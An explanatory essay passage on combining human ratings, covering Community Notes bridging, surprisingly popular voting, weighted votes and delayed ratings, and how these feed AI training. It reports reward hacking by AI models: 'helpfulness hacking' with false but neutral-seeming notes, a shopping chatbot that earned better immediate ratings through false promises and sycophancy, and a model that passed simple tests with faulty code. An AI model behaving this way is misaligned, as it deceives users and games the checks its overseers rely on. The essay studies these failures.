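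*Model-based Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) proves that if the estimated chance of being seen is wrong, the total is wrong. Suppose another 4,500 people saw B in an email that the site didn't log. B's correct total is then 40 / 0.25 = 160, and A should have won. Rarely seen items also get erratic totals. If only ten people saw item C and one approved, that one approval counts as 2,000, and C beats both A and B. If B's viewers were all specialists, no weight can tell us what everyone else would have thought.

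The chance that someone looks at a result is hard to estimate from real clicks. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) suggests that the look of the results, invalid clicks and deliberate manipulation can all distort the weights a model learns from click logs. The paper instead used fixed weights based on how often people clicked at each position, rising from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth. But people also click top results because they are better, so these weights may give too much credit to results further down.

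Herding survives both randomising and weighting, so the site also has to hide the vote counts.

### Approval from both camps

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to remove the effect of group loyalty from ratings. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Ranking items by approval from people who usually disagree is called bridging-based ranking.

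Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, describe how it works. It models each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

rating = general term + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

In X's model of note ratings, the general term reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term reflects how lenient a person is. Raters don't state their politics, so the calculation estimates their viewpoints from the ratings, giving similar numbers to people who rate the same notes alike. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoint numbers is positive and explains some of the approval as loyalty. Only the note term counts as helpfulness, and in the original version it had to be at least 0.40 for X to publish the note.

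Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The general term is 0.3, and no rater is unusually lenient.

| | Larger camp (80 raters) | Smaller camp (20 raters) | All raters | Note term | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 76 helpful (95%) | 3 helpful (15%) | 79% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Neutral note | 60 helpful (75%) | 15 helpful (75%) | 75% | 0.45 | 0 |

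The partisan note gets 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 0.95 in the larger camp and 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.15 in the smaller one. The partisan note wins a simple vote, but only the neutral note passes the 0.40 threshold. The note term here depends on the plain average of the two camps' approval rates, so having four times as many supporters in one camp doesn't help. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, also used a simpler rule that ranks statements by approval in the group that likes them least. Under that rule, the neutral note wins 75% to 15%.

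The real calculation also penalises large values, five times as heavily for the note term as for viewpoints. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where possible. As a side effect, notes with few ratings get scores close to zero, whatever their quality.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users outside the programme. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple vote, with at least 84% of ratings favourable, the reduction was 22%. The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose their algorithm. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, although that survey included some notes that scored too low for publication. These reductions also don't prove that the notes were accurate,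 since a persuasive false note could change people's minds too.

Bridging can only correct for divisions that the model includes. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis of division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the second axis and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding this axis to the model wouldn't by itself get the most divisive notes published, because their note terms stayed low in the refitted model. It would show that one side had found them helpful, but X would still have to decide whether a note must bridge both divisions.

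The method also withholds many helpful notes when ratings are scarce. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. It withheld 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater judged every note, but more than 40% when ratings were realistically sparse. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published none of them. The raters were simulated and X's full system has additional safeguards, so the exact share of raters needed to block every helpful note may differ in practice.

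### Training a model on cross-camp approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using this signal to train language models to write notes. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft. The system would then calculate the draft's note term from the predicted ratings and use it as the reward. A model trained this way couldn't gain much by pleasing one camp, as it could if the reward were the total number of favourable ratings. (The proposal calls this "reinforcement learning from community feedback", a name that Tong and colleagues use for training on citations, which involves no bridging.)

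The proposal warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model writes notes that seem neutral and well supported but are false. Both camps can miss the same error, so someone still needs to check the notes even when bridging is used. The proposal also predicts that a model that simply maximises the score will settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggests rewarding new approaches as well. The predicted ratings could also be unreliable. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on social media feeds, one ranking system had a language model guess whether average Republicans and Democrats would both value a post. The researchers didn't systematically validate those guesses, which might reflect stereotypes of each party.

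Language models can write notes with broad appeal even without such training. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a language model write 1,614 notes on X and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher.

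But X published just 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, so the penalty on the note term pulled their scores towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. A method that corrects for loyalty can therefore still reward visibility, and a model trained on the published scores might learn that a note's timing matters more than its quality.

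X now uses CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model trained further on Community Notes data about what people had found helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). CN Grok is part of an automated system that wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that X published, while using only 22% of raters' judgements.

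These figures don't show how much the training helped, because the system also uses an ordinary Grok model, chooses posts that are likely to earn a published note, rejects weak drafts and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Success also means approval from the same community whose ratings trained the model. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But the study dates from 2024, before AI writers joined, so it can't rule out helpfulness hacking.

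### Answers that are more popular than expected

A majority can also be wrong because its members share a misconception. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person what they think the answer is and how they expect others to answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

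*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65% say yes and expect 80% of people to agree with them. The other 35% know the answer, but also know that the mistake is common, and expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is

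0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 70% = 76.5%

"No" gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 23.5%, and "yes" gets fewer than predicted, so the method picks "no", which is correct. It works because people who know the right answer can often predict that others will get it wrong, but people who get it wrong seldom expect others to disagree.

According to MIT, where two of the researchers worked, the "surprisingly popular" method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices. It also made 24.2% fewer than a basic confidence-weighted vote. It did less well at predicting the winners of American football games when *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested it on 216 games.

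| Share of games predicted correctly | All participants | Participants with tested expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| Majority | 53.9% | 59.0% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 55.6% | 59.7% |
| Surprisingly popular | 51.4% | 60.2% |

The voting methods' results differ by only a few games, so the differences could be chance. But the method needs some voters who know both the answer and why others get it wrong, and hardly anyone knows that about an upcoming game.

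The method has also had mixed results with groups of language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses correlations between models' answers to infer what each model would expect the others to answer. Under its assumptions, the surprisingly popular answer is right less often than the majority's. An inverted version, which uses the expectations that would follow if each model had given a different answer, does better than both. In one worked example, the majority is right seven times in eight, the original method three times in four and the inverted version every time. The standard method also assumes a large panel, so *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had to adapt it to pool marks from three AI models, and treated the results as exploratory.

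The method could correct for fame that voters know about. If 60% of readers prefer a celebrity's essay but people expected 80% to, the rival essay is surprisingly popular. In the abstract of *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. However, the tests that MIT lists had recorded answers, including auction prices, which are themselves a kind of approval. On a matter of taste, an answer may be more popular than expected without being better.

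Upvotes and citations don't come with predictions of what others will choose, so developers would have to collect new data. Voters must also answer honestly, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes. Someone who understands the rule can help their favourite by predicting that nobody else will choose it.

### Giving some voters more weight

In the football study, limiting the vote to people with tested expertise raised the majority's accuracy by about five percentage points, more than any change in the voting rule did for the whole group. The gain was only 11 games, but it suggests that who votes can matter more than the rule for combining their votes.

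If each voter's accuracy is known, the best weight for a yes-or-no question is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance that the voter is right. An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and an amateur who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The expert therefore outvotes five amateurs who disagree with her, but not six. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which combines language models' answers this way, notes that the formula is optimal only if voters make their mistakes independently. If all six amateurs took their answer from the same website, they should count as little more than one voter. Experts who learned from the same teachers can share mistakes as well.

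If a site weights votes by each voter's accuracy, it must measure that accuracy on questions with known answers. If it instead weights votes by reputation points or citations, it counts earlier approval twice and gives people who owe their standing to fame or early luck even more influence over what succeeds next.

On X's Community Notes, tying users' standing to agreement may have pushed some raters to conform. Since September 2022, users have needed a record of ratings that match the system's final verdicts before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. People who had joined before the change shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that some raters had begun to choose ratings to match the verdict they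 expected. X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the rule may not explain the whole shift.

They propose weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method first uses the Community Notes model to predict each rating from the rater's leniency and viewpoint and from the note itself. It then gives more weight to people whose ratings stay close to these predictions:

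weight = 1 / (average squared prediction error)

Under this weighting method, a person who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep full influence if they disagree in a steady pattern. The method's average error on later ratings was 5.73% lower than the standard method's, and its median error was 27.99% lower. These results show only that it predicts ratings better. The weights may not favour good judgement, because someone who loyally follows a party line is also predictable, while a careful reader who judges every note afresh may look erratic. To test this, researchers would need notes that someone had checked for accuracy.

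### Asking again later

Developers can reduce the influence of momentary pleasure by asking for ratings once users know the outcome. In the simulated shopping described earlier, Liang and colleagues found that this stopped false promises from earning the chatbot better ratings. They argue that an immediate rating depends on the customer's prediction of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence.

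In an online study, 200 participants shopped with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on later ratings. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
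| True usefulness (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although people who used the first one would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. The training also had a small effect outside shopping. On a test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on later ratings 0.667.

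Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation doesn't reward the chatbot for deception, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. But a simulator that wrongly predicts how careers or marriages turn out would still reward bad advice. Real outcomes also involve luck. A patient may resent sound advice because a rare complication followed it, and a gambler may praise a reckless tip that paid off. Luck averages out over many similar cases, but it can distort a single user's rating.

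Later ratings also come only from the user, so they still leave out other people whom the advice affected.

### Checking the result instead

For some tasks, developers don't need approval data. A program can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check every step of a formal proof. Tong and colleagues credit training on rewards from such checks with large gains in mathematical reasoning and programming. If the program checks only the result, fame, charm and agreement can't earn a reward.

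A check still covers only what its designers thought to include. As described earlier, a model rewarded for passing two simple tests learned to write faulty programs that were harder to read. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that anyone will find it useful. If a developer rewards only the parts of an answer that a program can check, the reward does nothing to preserve the rest, such as a clear explanation or a considerate tone.

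Checks and votes can be combined, with each used for what it measures best. For questions about medicines, a pharmacist could first reject every answer with a wrong dose, and patients could then choose the clearest of the rest. A confident but dangerous answer would never reach the vote, and patients' preferences would affect training only through their choice between safe answers.

Kindness and good personal advice are much harder to check. Nobody can write a test for whether a letter of condolence is comforting, so approval may be the best evidence available. But it matters whom developers ask, because only the bereaved recipient can say whether the letter helped. The person who requested it can only say whether it sounds right.
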